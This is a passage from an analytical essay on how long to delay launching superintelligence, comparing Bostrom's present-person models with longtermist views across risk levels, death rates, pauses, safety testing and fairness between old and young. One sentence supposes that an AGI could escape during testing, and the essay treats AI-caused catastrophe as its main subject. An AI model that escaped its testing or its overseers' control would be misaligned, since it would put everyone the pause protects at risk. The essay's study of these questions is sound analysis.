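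Lifland estimated that saving a living person costs about $1,000 through work on pandemics and $1,250 through preventing nuclear war. By his estimates AI safety costs less than either, but only because he assumed a 10% risk from AI. At 3%, AI safety would cost as much per life as preventing nuclear war, and at 1% it would cost $3,750, three times as much. Someone who counts only the living would then move her money to the other two dangers. A longtermist would have much less reason to move money to preventing nuclear war, because Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ends humanity's prospects at 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% risk from AI.

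The exact crossing points are unreliable. Lifland said he assumed nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but his nuclear figure uses a cost about ten times higher than his pandemic figure implies. At the lower cost, preventing nuclear war would save a life for about $125 and would be more cost-effective than AI safety even at a 10% risk. He considered all of these numbers uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred.

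A reply to *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* shows why the level of risk can matter even when the achievable reduction stays the same. Suppose that only people now alive count, that nearly all the value in their lives would come after a safe superintelligence, and that a nuclear war will kill half of them before then unless we prevent it. We can either prevent the war or raise the chance that superintelligence is safe by one percentage point. If that chance would otherwise be zero, preventing the war achieves almost nothing, because the survivors would still not get a safe superintelligence. If it is already 99%, preventing the war secures 99% of the possible value, while AI research secures only 50%. The example favors preventing the war by assuming that it is otherwise certain, but in the second case prevention is still better if the probability of war is above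 about 2%.

Someone who cares only about people alive today might also keep working on AI but focus on disasters that fall short of extinction. Among AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, those with survivors would account for most of the expected deaths if fewer than about one in eleven killed everyone. She might then care more about attacks on power grids and water supplies than about a takeover by a superintelligence. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI might cause a major harm event, its forecasters most commonly pointed to errors in critical infrastructure and to cyberattacks.

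### Doubts about the price

Several people thought Lifland had underestimated the cost of reducing AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser, then a grantmaker in AI governance, expected that the projects funders could actually find would reduce AI risk by substantially less than the 80,000 Hours figure suggested. Lifland tended to agree, and added that researchers who give very optimistic figures may need to believe in their own work to stay motivated. One reader argued that each further reduction in risk would cost more than the last, but Lifland wasn't sure this applied to AI safety. The field was so young that it might have no obvious easy wins to use up, and he couldn't tell whether past efforts, apart from attracting people to the field, had done more good than harm.

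Another reader pointed out that Lifland hadn't allowed for the people now alive who will die of other causes before a late catastrophe. If the average person has 40 years left and the danger is spread evenly over a century, it threatens only about 40% as many people alive today as Lifland assumed, and the cost per life rises from $375 to about $940. The correction hardly matters if Hubinger is right that the danger comes within a decade. It matters much more to someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely over the whole century, since the low probability and the later date both weaken the case based on people alive today.

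Lifland had also given a range of $125 to $1,250 per life saved for work on existential risk in general. A critic objected that this range was a funding target. It came from a proposal to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk, and an offer to pay that much doesn't show that any project can achieve the reduction at that price. Linch, who made the proposal, replied that the projects might still turn out to be that cost-effective, but said he had done much of the thinking behind his figures in a single afternoon.

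Lifland used the same range to question Alexander's remark that $30 million could probably reduce the risk of apocalypse by much more than one in a million. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is equivalent to paying $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points, which is only three times the top of the range. Lifland thought the estimates were too rough to treat such a gap as obvious. Alexander's claim also becomes harder to believe as the risk falls, because one in a million is a hundred-thousandth of a 10% risk but a thousandth of a 0.1% risk.

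Alexander replied that exercises like Lifland's can't settle what anyone should do because they leave out too many other awkward questions, such as whether the end of farm animals' suffering should count in extinction's favour. He said that, to the extent he was a longtermist, it was because he felt extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Someone who holds the present-person view can't say this. If Alexander would still be concerned about AI safety at a 0.1% risk, that is probably because he isn't counting only people alive today.

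### If the danger never passes

A longtermist's patience depends on there being a long future to protect. Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high tend to overlook what this does to the value of reducing it. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. Surviving the present century is then worth

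v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

which is five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and a hundred if it is 1%. Now suppose that we reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving it rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

and the level of risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 1%. At ten billion lives a century, that comes to 5 billion lives. If the risk is 20%, halving it also saves 820 million people now alive, so the longtermist stake is only about six times the present one, nowhere near the 12,500 future people for each living person on Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate.

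The argument therefore most weakens the case of longtermists who are very pessimistic about every century to come. If the lasting risk is low, each percentage point of risk we remove now protects a longer future. One point is worth a twentieth of a century if r is 20% and a whole century if r is 1%. On the present-person view, a point is worth 82 million lives in either case.

Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become very low if we get through it. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. If we survive this century, we can then expect about 10,000 more, so halving this century's risk adds 1,000 centuries in expectation, or ten trillion lives. AI fits this story better than nuclear weapons, which are dangerous for as long as they exist, because the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger we face only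 once. A superintelligence with good aims might also protect us from other dangers.

Thorstad doubts there are good grounds for expecting this. The fall in risk would have to be very steep, cover every serious threat and last for a very long time. But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident of it. If their credence that the perils will end in this way is 5%, halving the present risk is worth about 500 billion lives. At 0.5%, it is still worth about 55 billion, or nearly 70 times the number of living people saved. Nobody has a good way to choose between 5% and 0.5%. The reply also relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous population, so it won't persuade anyone who already distrusts that kind of reasoning.

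It also gives longtermists a reason to hurry. If a well-designed superintelligence would end the time of perils, every year without one is another year of exposure to all the other risks. This is why the waits in the last column of the table are so much shorter than in the column before it.

### Claims too small to add up

All of these calculations add together small chances for a great many people. Some moral philosophers reject this because they think we should compare the claims of individuals. On their view, no number of very weak claims can outweigh a much stronger one, just as no number of mild headaches would justify letting someone die. Emma Curran argues that, on such views, people in the far future usually have only extremely weak claims to our help in preventing catastrophes, because each of them is very unlikely to benefit from these efforts, however many of them there may be.

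Similar reasoning can weaken the claims of people alive today when the risk is low. Someone with 40 years left gains eight years of life expectancy if we remove a 20% risk of immediate extinction, and about five months if we remove a 1% risk. If we can lower the risk by only one in a million, the gain is 21 minutes. Suppose removing the risk requires delaying superintelligence by a year, and a woman dies during that year who would have lived another 40 years without the delay. A gain of eight years for each other person is a serious claim to set against hers, but a gain of five months may not be. On a view that doesn't add up weak claims, the delay might then be wrong, even if it harmed only her and saved 82 million people in expectation.

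One way to resist this is to look at what would happen to people instead of at their chances. If each of 8.2 billion people faced a separate 1% risk of death, about 82 million would almost certainly die, and each of them would have as strong a claim as the woman. With extinction, however, either everyone dies or nobody does, so there is a 99% chance that removing the risk saves nobody. Curran argues that people in the far future still have very weak claims when we look at outcomes instead of chances, because we have to discount those claims for how unlikely the outcomes are. Many readers will take the conclusion about the 82 million as a reason to reject such views.

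Even these views don't imply that we should ignore small risks that we can remove without much sacrifice. Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it later wounds a child. The chance that any particular child would step on it was tiny, but burying the glass would have taken a minute, and nobody had a stronger claim against burying it. Safety research that a company pays for out of its profits may be like burying the glass. A long delay to remove a small risk is different, because the delay would deprive some people of most of their lives.

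## How long to wait before building superintelligence

So far we have compared a delay with all the risk it would remove. In practice, researchers would probably make a dangerous system safer gradually. Each extra year of delay would then add less safety than the year before, while people kept dying at about the same rate, and eventually waiting another year would no longer be worth it. When that happens depends on whose losses we count, but we can use the same model to find the time for both views.

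### A stopping rule for people alive today

Bostrom extends his comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it to include launching it later. As before, the yearly risk of death is m0 (1/40, or 2.5%) until the launch and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful one. The probability that a launch causes catastrophe is p0 today and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. The continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), so if the probability falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

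If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r × t)) / m1

years. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the share of them still alive by then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

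t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy, which is 1% of 1,400. Waiting a year removes two points, so it adds about 28 years. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of 28 years, or 27 after counting the year that people live while they wait. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, so the best wait is about eight months. If the risk were 10%, people would gain about 14 years by waiting a year and lose about 30, so people alive today should want to launch immediately.

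The formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach the threshold. From 50%, it takes 9.4 years.

If the model in Bostrom's paper gives a best delay of three years today, it will give two years when we run it again next year, because the risk will be lower by then. A commenter under the forum version of the paper had worried that the answer would be three years every time, so that no one would ever launch.

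### The same rule with a different death rate

For a longtermist who takes an impersonal view, what matters most is whether humanity survives to have a long future. Let b be the background risk, here the yearly chance that something other than advanced AI causes extinction, and suppose that a successful launch would end it. The chance that humanity lasts until the launch and then survives it is

S(t) = e^(−b × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r × t))

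Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch but gives other disasters another year to happen. Suppose other disasters occur at an annual rate b, and the probability that launching causes a catastrophe falls at a proportional rate r per year. The two effects balance when that probability has fallen to b/(b + r), so a longtermist should launch then.

Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder that weighs the same two dangers. In that model, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at the same percentage rate as background risk is reducing our chance of surviving until launch. If the probability of catastrophe falls at a steady rate, the model gives the same threshold.

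The rule for people alive today is almost identical. If success let them live forever, m1 would be zero and their threshold would be m0/(m0 + r), which is the longtermist's rule with a person's yearly risk of death in place of humanity's yearly risk of extinction. Living forever rather than 1,400 years would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, so once lives are very long, their exact length hardly affects timing. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the difference between the two yearly risks. Bostrom puts a person's risk at 2.5%. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, the longtermist's figure is 25 times smaller.

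If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, a longtermist should launch when the risk reaches 0.94%, which takes 38 years from a starting risk of 50% and 29 years from 20%. The table shows how the best time to wait changes with the speed of safety progress. The figures for people alive today use Bostrom's formula, and the longtermist figures assume a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | People alive today, from 20% | Longtermist, from 20% | People alive today, from 50% | Longtermist, from 50% |
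|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 3 months |
| 1% | No wait | 79 years | No wait | 170 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

In the third row, the longtermist waits about 28 years longer than someone concerned with people alive today, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and the difference would be the same at 99%. This is a problem for the convergence claim, because a larger risk makes both sides want to wait longer but doesn't bring their launch dates closer together.

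Faster safety progress brings the two sides closer. If researchers could remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk each year, the two sides would differ by less than a year and a half on how long to wait, a gap too small for most governments to plan around. They also agree, or nearly agree, if safety work achieves almost nothing, because then neither side gains much by waiting. They disagree most between these extremes. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people alive today die much faster than the danger shrinks, but the danger still shrinks much faster than the risk from other disasters builds up. Nobody knows which row of the table describes our situation, and two people with the same moral view could easily disagree about it.

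The difference between the thresholds also affects how much a longtermist gains from safety research. Suppose a government that counts only people alive today faces a 30% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year. It will launch in four and a half years, when the risk reaches 18.6%. If a laboratory discovers a technique that cuts the risk to 18.6% overnight, the government will launch immediately. People alive today get superintelligence four and a half years sooner, but the risk at launch is the same. To lower that risk, longtermists who fund such research would need a larger breakthrough, or would have to persuade the government to keep waiting.

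### What each side asks of the other

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Concern for people alive today then favors launching after eight months, when the average person now alive can expect to live another 1,121 years and humanity has an 81% chance of survival. Concern for the long-term future favors launching after 29 years, which raises humanity's chance to 96% but lowers the average person's life expectancy to 692 years. Choosing the later date reduces the expected years of people alive today by 38%, while choosing the earlier one reduces the future's expected value to a longtermist by about 15%.

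The two sides could compromise without either giving up that much. One reader reprogrammed Bostrom's model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the same case, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,008 more years. The reader also found a mistake in Bostrom's table of waiting times. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

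Waiting past the date that maximizes life expectancy for people alive today reduces it only slightly at first, because the safety they gain almost makes up for the years they lose. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today, but a little about those who come later, should therefore want to wait much longer than someone who holds the strict present-person view. Bostrom doesn't endorse the strict view as a complete account of ethics. In reply to critics, he called it a possible component of a more plausible, complex view.

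### The price of one percentage point

Another way to compare the two views is by the longest delay each would accept to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the risk is 20%, lowering it by one point adds 14 years to the life expectancy of people alive today, while each year of delay shortens it by 27 years. They should therefore accept a delay of up to about six months.

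A longtermist who assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year should accept 12.5 years of delay for one percentage point of safety. A longtermist who thought humanity faced no other dangers would accept far more, because waiting would lose only the time itself. If civilisation could last a billion years, they would accept about 12.5 million years of delay for the same point. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue for long delays.

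Delaying superintelligence may not shorten humanity's future at all. If our history would last a billion years from whenever superintelligence arrives, a year's delay just makes the same things happen a year later. We lose a year only if something outside our control, such as the ageing of the stars, fixes the date on which history ends, and even then we lose one year in a billion. An impersonal view gives very little weight to speed for its own sake, so a longtermist who wants to hurry needs another reason.

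A longtermist who is willing to wait millions of years before launching superintelligence might not need to wait nearly that long. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it halves every six and a half years. Even a longtermist whose only objection to waiting was the lost time would then launch after about 160 years, when the remaining risk was around one in a hundred million. This is only an illustration, because safety research could not realistically continue so smoothly for so long.

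### A death rate three times too high

Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the real rate of about 0.76%. This difference greatly affects the best waiting time.

At the real death rate, a year's delay harms people alive today much less. Lowering a 20% risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of nearly two years, up from six months. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the risk level at which it is best to launch drops from 18.6% to 6.1%. The best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it starts at 50%.

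These revised waits are somewhat too long, because they assume that the death rate stays at 0.76%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, since no newborns will join the group to keep the average down, but it won't reach 2.5% for several decades. Even if it were already 1%, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would be more than eight years.

Bostrom says he rounds remaining life expectancy to 40 years for simplicity. He tries other death rates only as changes that might happen once researchers have a system ready to launch, such as a medical breakthrough or a more dangerous world. He reasonably advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but the 40-year figure accounts for much of the apparent urgency. A government that relied on the eight-month figure would launch about ten years too early for the people it was trying to help.

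In the same case, the correction also narrows the gap between the two views' launch dates from 28 years to about 18. The longtermist's 29-year wait now reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by less than 7%, or somewhat more if we allow for ageing. But those who die during the wait still get none of the extra centuries.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several refinements to his model, all with the 2.5% death rate. In the first, people care 3% less about each successive year, so they have less reason to gamble on a very long life. When the risk falls by 10% a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 if it starts at 50%. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching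 at once to waiting 29 years.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch. If the risk starts at 20%, they should launch immediately, and if it starts at 50%, they should wait 6.7 years. If life would become vastly better, discounting favors launching sooner rather than later, as it did before, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. For an unlimited improvement, they should launch once the risk falls to 19% without discounting, or 34% with it. The threshold stays below 100% because, when the risk is high and falling quickly, even people who care only about the better life do better to wait until they have a good chance of getting it.

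Finally, Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. This makes people more cautious, so the best waits rise again, to 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. These are close to the waits in the original model because the three changes largely cancel out. People with these preferences would still launch when the risk was roughly one in five.

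We can infer little from this about the longtermist's threshold, which depends on the chance of other disasters and not on how people value their own lives.

### Why the model favours a short pause at the end

Assuming that risk falls steadily makes the calculation easier but is not very realistic. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two parts. The first lasts until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people. The second is a deliberate pause between building that system and launching it.

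He expects the pause to be more productive, at least at first. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors and guess which of their findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail and use its abilities to speed up their own work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow.

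One of his scenarios starts with AGI already available. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then at 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 10% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8% over the next five.

The table gives the best length of pause in this scenario. The middle column gives Bostrom's figures, which assume the 3% discount rate, the better life and the caution described above. The last column applies the longtermist rule from earlier, again with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

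| Risk when AGI arrives | People alive today | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No pause | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 78 years |

The recommended pauses are often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the model assumes that safety progress slows abruptly at those points, which makes further waiting less worthwhile. The advice to pause for a year or so therefore depends on Bostrom's guess that the productive period will last about that long. If it lasted four years, the model would probably recommend a pause of about four years. It seems sound to wait while safety work is productive and stop when it slows, but we can't use the model to find the right length of a pause because its assumptions largely determine the answer.

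Bostrom also runs this scenario with a lower yearly death rate during the pause, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. The real rate of 0.76% lies between this and his usual 2.5%, so the best pause for people alive today should lie between his two results. With a starting risk of 20%, the pause is 1.3 years at either death rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the lower death rate lengthens it from 1.3 years to 6.3, so the best pause could be several times as long as the table shows.

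If AGI arrives with a 20% risk, both views favour the first 1.3 years of the pause. They will disagree later about when to end it, but an official who counts only people alive today and a longtermist colleague could both vote to start it. This agreement is useful because the hardest political step may be pausing at all when a system is ready to use.

They disagree about how quickly to reach that stage. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and people could speed up development as much as they liked, those now alive would do best to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A longtermist would rather use all five years, because early research removes 5% of the risk each year, while the last years of a long pause remove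 only 2%.

The case for hurrying also assumes that AGI does no harm until somebody decides to launch it. If a system could escape during testing or thieves could copy it, the pause itself would be dangerous, and reaching it sooner would be less attractive on either view.

### Waiting for evidence

The models so far assume that people know how large the risk is. Bostrom drops this assumption in a version with safety tests. When AGI arrives, the probability of catastrophe could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing each test equals the risk at that moment, so a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. After each result, the decision-makers revise their estimate of the risk and choose whether to launch or keep working.

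In the scenario where AGI is already available, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People alive today are better off in both cases, because safe systems are launched sooner and dangerous ones are held back longer. The benefits are small, at most about 4%, but Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

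People who hold either view should want such tests but may react differently to the results. Suppose a series of passes lowers the estimated risk to 5%, and another year's work would cut that risk by a tenth. On the present-person view, this is low enough to launch, even at the real death rate. A longtermist would want to keep testing until the estimate was below 1%. Ruling out a danger that small would take many more passes, and perhaps better tests than anyone knows how to design.

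Bostrom notes that the value of tests also depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. A company that has already announced a launch date may find it hard to act on a failed test.

### What faster growth is worth

In Bostrom's models, the case for speed comes mainly from longer lives. AI could also make people much richer, and Charles Jones, whose work on prevention spending we discussed earlier, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much danger that would justify. In Bostrom's summary of the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If that risk were 1%, running the AI for 40 years would mean a one-in-three chance that everyone died.

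The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income improves people's lives as much as the last, the planner has a reason to keep the AI running for a long time. If each doubling matters much less than the one before, the planner should switch the AI off early or never switch it on, because people soon have nearly everything that money can give them and it makes little sense to risk their lives for more.

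Jones found that people should tolerate far more danger if AI also lowers death rates. This fits with earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall, who pointed out that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them but extra years of life remain valuable. So an economist who counts only people alive today could still be quite cautious if they expect AI to bring mostly wealth, but much bolder if they expect it to cure ageing.

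*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by letting society pause AI to work on safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. The program had found solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases. This mistake is easy to make when safety progress comes in bursts, because a launch date can be much better than dates a few months either side of it and still be worse than one many years later.

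### Why a longtermist might still hurry

In these models, a longtermist favors a long wait only if the background risk of extinction from other causes is low. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about eight years when it is 1% a year. A longtermist would be in as much of a hurry as the people in Bostrom's model only if they put the background risk at about 2.4% a year, which would give humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting a century.

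Few people think that things are that bad today, but the risk could rise. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of AGI might make it easier to build biological weapons, operate swarms of autonomous drones or start a major war. If a long pause leaves everyone with these systems but without the superintelligence that could defend against them, each year of the pause may be more dangerous than a year is now. Concern for people alive today would then give the same reason to hurry as concern for the long-term future, and in some cases a stronger one. For example, a war that killed a third of humanity would be a disaster for people alive today even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century.

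In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call a lasting danger of this kind a state risk, as opposed to a one-time transition risk. Bostrom summarises an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner as arguing that faster growth can improve our long-run chance of survival even if it adds to the danger now, because we become rich enough to pay for safety sooner and spend less time exposed. The argument is strongest for dangers such as nuclear war and weakest for superintelligence, where most of the risk may come during the transition.

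A longtermist can also respond to a high background risk by trying to lower it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends reducing every source of existential risk, partly by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. In the model, cutting the background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the best wait from 29 years to 51 and lowers the AI risk at launch from about 0.9% to 0.09%. Protection against pandemics would therefore give a longtermist more time to make AI safe, much as research on ageing would give more time to people alive today.

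Bostrom is also cautious about delay because it could change who builds AI. If careful companies stop, work may continue in secret or in countries that refuse to cooperate. Suppose a pause immediately gives the lead to a developer whose system is twice as likely to kill everyone. If further safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year, it takes six and a half years to return to its original level. A three-year pause would therefore put both people alive today and the long-term future in more danger than no pause. This objection applies to short pauses that some developers ignore. A long one might still be worthwhile to a longtermist, though probably not to a 70-year-old concerned with their own lifespan.

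A pause might also never end, because each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to put it off a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps finding the water too cold. He also fears that a government might need a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce a long pause, and that the world could drift towards totalitarianism.

For a longtermist, a permanent ban or a permanent tyranny could be nearly as bad as extinction, so we can add the chance of either to the background risk. If a pause has a 1% chance each year of leading to one of these outcomes, on top of the 0.1% chance of extinction, the longtermist's best wait falls from 29 years to about seven. People who counted only the living should wait 11 years at the real death rate, so on these assumptions the longtermist would want to launch sooner than they would, at a risk of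 about 9%.

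## Whose interests and wishes the case for speed counts

The launch dates in Bostrom's models are best for an average person, but they can be far too late for some people and far too early for others. So someone who counts only people alive today still has to choose a standard for judging launch dates. She could add up everyone's expected years of life, ask whether the risks and benefits are distributed fairly, or ask what people themselves want, and these standards can lead to different dates.

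### Eighty and ten

Suppose a government is considering a ten-year delay. The risk of catastrophe is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, so it will be about 7% when the delay ends. Suppose also, using round figures for a rich country, that an 80-year-old woman has a 40% chance of living another ten years and a 10-year-old boy has a 99.8% chance. If the government launches now, each has an 80% chance of getting Bostrom's 1,400 years. If it waits, her chance falls to 37% and his rises to 93%. The delay takes about 590 years off her life expectancy and adds about 190 to his.

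He also has much more to lose than she does if the launch goes wrong. Without superintelligence, she can expect perhaps nine more years and he can expect 70. A 20% chance of immediate death reduces that expectation by less than two years for her and by 14 for him.

The boy should want to wait much longer than ten years. A healthy child in a rich country is already less likely to die this year than one of the rejuvenated adults in Bostrom's model, so at first he loses nothing by waiting. If his yearly risk of death reaches about 0.2% by the age of 40, then under Bostrom's timing rule he would choose a launch in his late thirties, when the AI risk is down to about 1%. He would wait roughly 28 years and a longtermist in the same case would wait 29, so a ten-year-old can want almost the same date as the longtermist without caring about future generations. By the same rule, the woman should want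 an immediate launch even if the risk were 40%.

Bostrom accepts that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and secure. He also sees a political problem if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick. It would always suit them to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons to wait may be in charge.

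### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter delay before launch, because people with poor lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds.

Suppose there are four boys like the one above for every such woman. The ten-year delay gains the boys a total of 760 years and loses her about 590, so if every year counts equally, the government should wait. But if each of her years counts one and a half times as much because she is worse off, her loss is equivalent to about 890 years, and the government should launch now.

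She has fewer years left, but it's not clear that this makes her worse off, because she has already had 80. Bostrom doesn't think those 80 years should count against her. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. The younger one doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare their total lifespans, which are the same.

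By that measure, however, the woman isn't obviously unfortunate. At the death rates I have assumed she will die at about 89 and the boy at about 80. Bostrom suggests that people of around 80 have the shortest total lives in rich countries, but this depends on life expectancy continuing to rise as it has recently, so that today's children benefit from decades of medical progress. Even then the difference would probably be a few years in a life of about 90, which is a weak reason to give her much extra weight. It would be a strong reason if ordinary medicine were going to stop ageing in 30 years without any help from superintelligence, because the boy would live to benefit and she would not. (The full cup view gives priority to the boy instead, because she has already had her 70 years.)

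Bostrom's case for giving extra weight to the poor is partly separate. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years, but he says the gap doesn't close. On average, then, poor people have fewer years left to live and less comfortable lives to lose.

This assumes they would get the medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves such questions outside his paper. They matter a great deal here. A 50-year-old farmer in a poor country would face the whole risk of extinction on the day of the launch. If the treatments took 30 years to reach his village, he would probably never receive the benefit meant to justify that risk.

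### The deal that kills 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A commenter under the forum version of the paper thought this undermined much of the argument. The go/no-go model breaks even at a 97% chance of extinction. Suppose instead that a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is then 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have without a launch. Launching therefore has the better average, even though it would kill nearly eight billion people to extend the lives of about 250 million.

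The commenter then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this deal to the original gamble, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. But the deal is plainly horrible, so the gamble must be at least as bad.

Bostrom replied that this model was never meant to show which risks are acceptable, and pointed to his later models. The commenter answered that those have the same problem with a smaller number. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. The matching deal would kill about 2.6 billion people.

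Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were the same. But surely hardly anyone would approve a launch that was certain to release a disease that killed 97% of people, even if nobody killed them deliberately or chose the victims. His other reply was that a lottery gives everyone equal chances but very unequal results, and some egalitarians object to unequal results. But a launch that killed everyone would produce perfectly equal results, and that would be little reason to approve it.

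I think the example shows that a larger total of life-years is not enough to justify a launch. It is a weaker argument against all gambles, because part of what makes the deal horrible is that 3% of people gain centuries of life through the deaths of everyone else. When everyone lives or dies together, nobody gains from others' deaths, so a person could consistently refuse the deal and still accept a small shared risk.

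### What people want besides more years

Bostrom's models count how long people live and how good their lives are. One critic on the forum objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The paper does discuss care for other people. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. But people love their parents and grandparents too, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He replied that the wish for the world to go on belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk, which he had postponed.

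Another critic was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily until they died. A count of life-years among people now alive would show no loss.

Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on amenities for current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and often leave large debts to later generations. Someone else pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that most people's concern for the distant future is limited, which few of the critics had denied. But even limited concern can lengthen the best wait from months to years, as the reader's reprogrammed version of Bostrom's model showed.

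The present-person view can respect living people's wishes about humanity's future. If a man alive today wants humanity to outlast him, extinction would defeat that aim as well as end his life. A view that counts living people's aims can therefore give weight to the distant future for their sake, but only as much as they do.

The paper also had a defender on the forum, who praised it for taking living people seriously and argued that a pause would delay medicine that might save billions of them, including the readers' own parents. The defender rejected any moral calculation in which 10²³ possible people make everyone now alive negligible, and said that blocking a cure by regulation is a harm, like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Somebody replied that a patient can sue the factory that gave him cancer but not the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. The defender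 conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, because if the risk is high, the same parents have a good reason to want a pause.

### Consent

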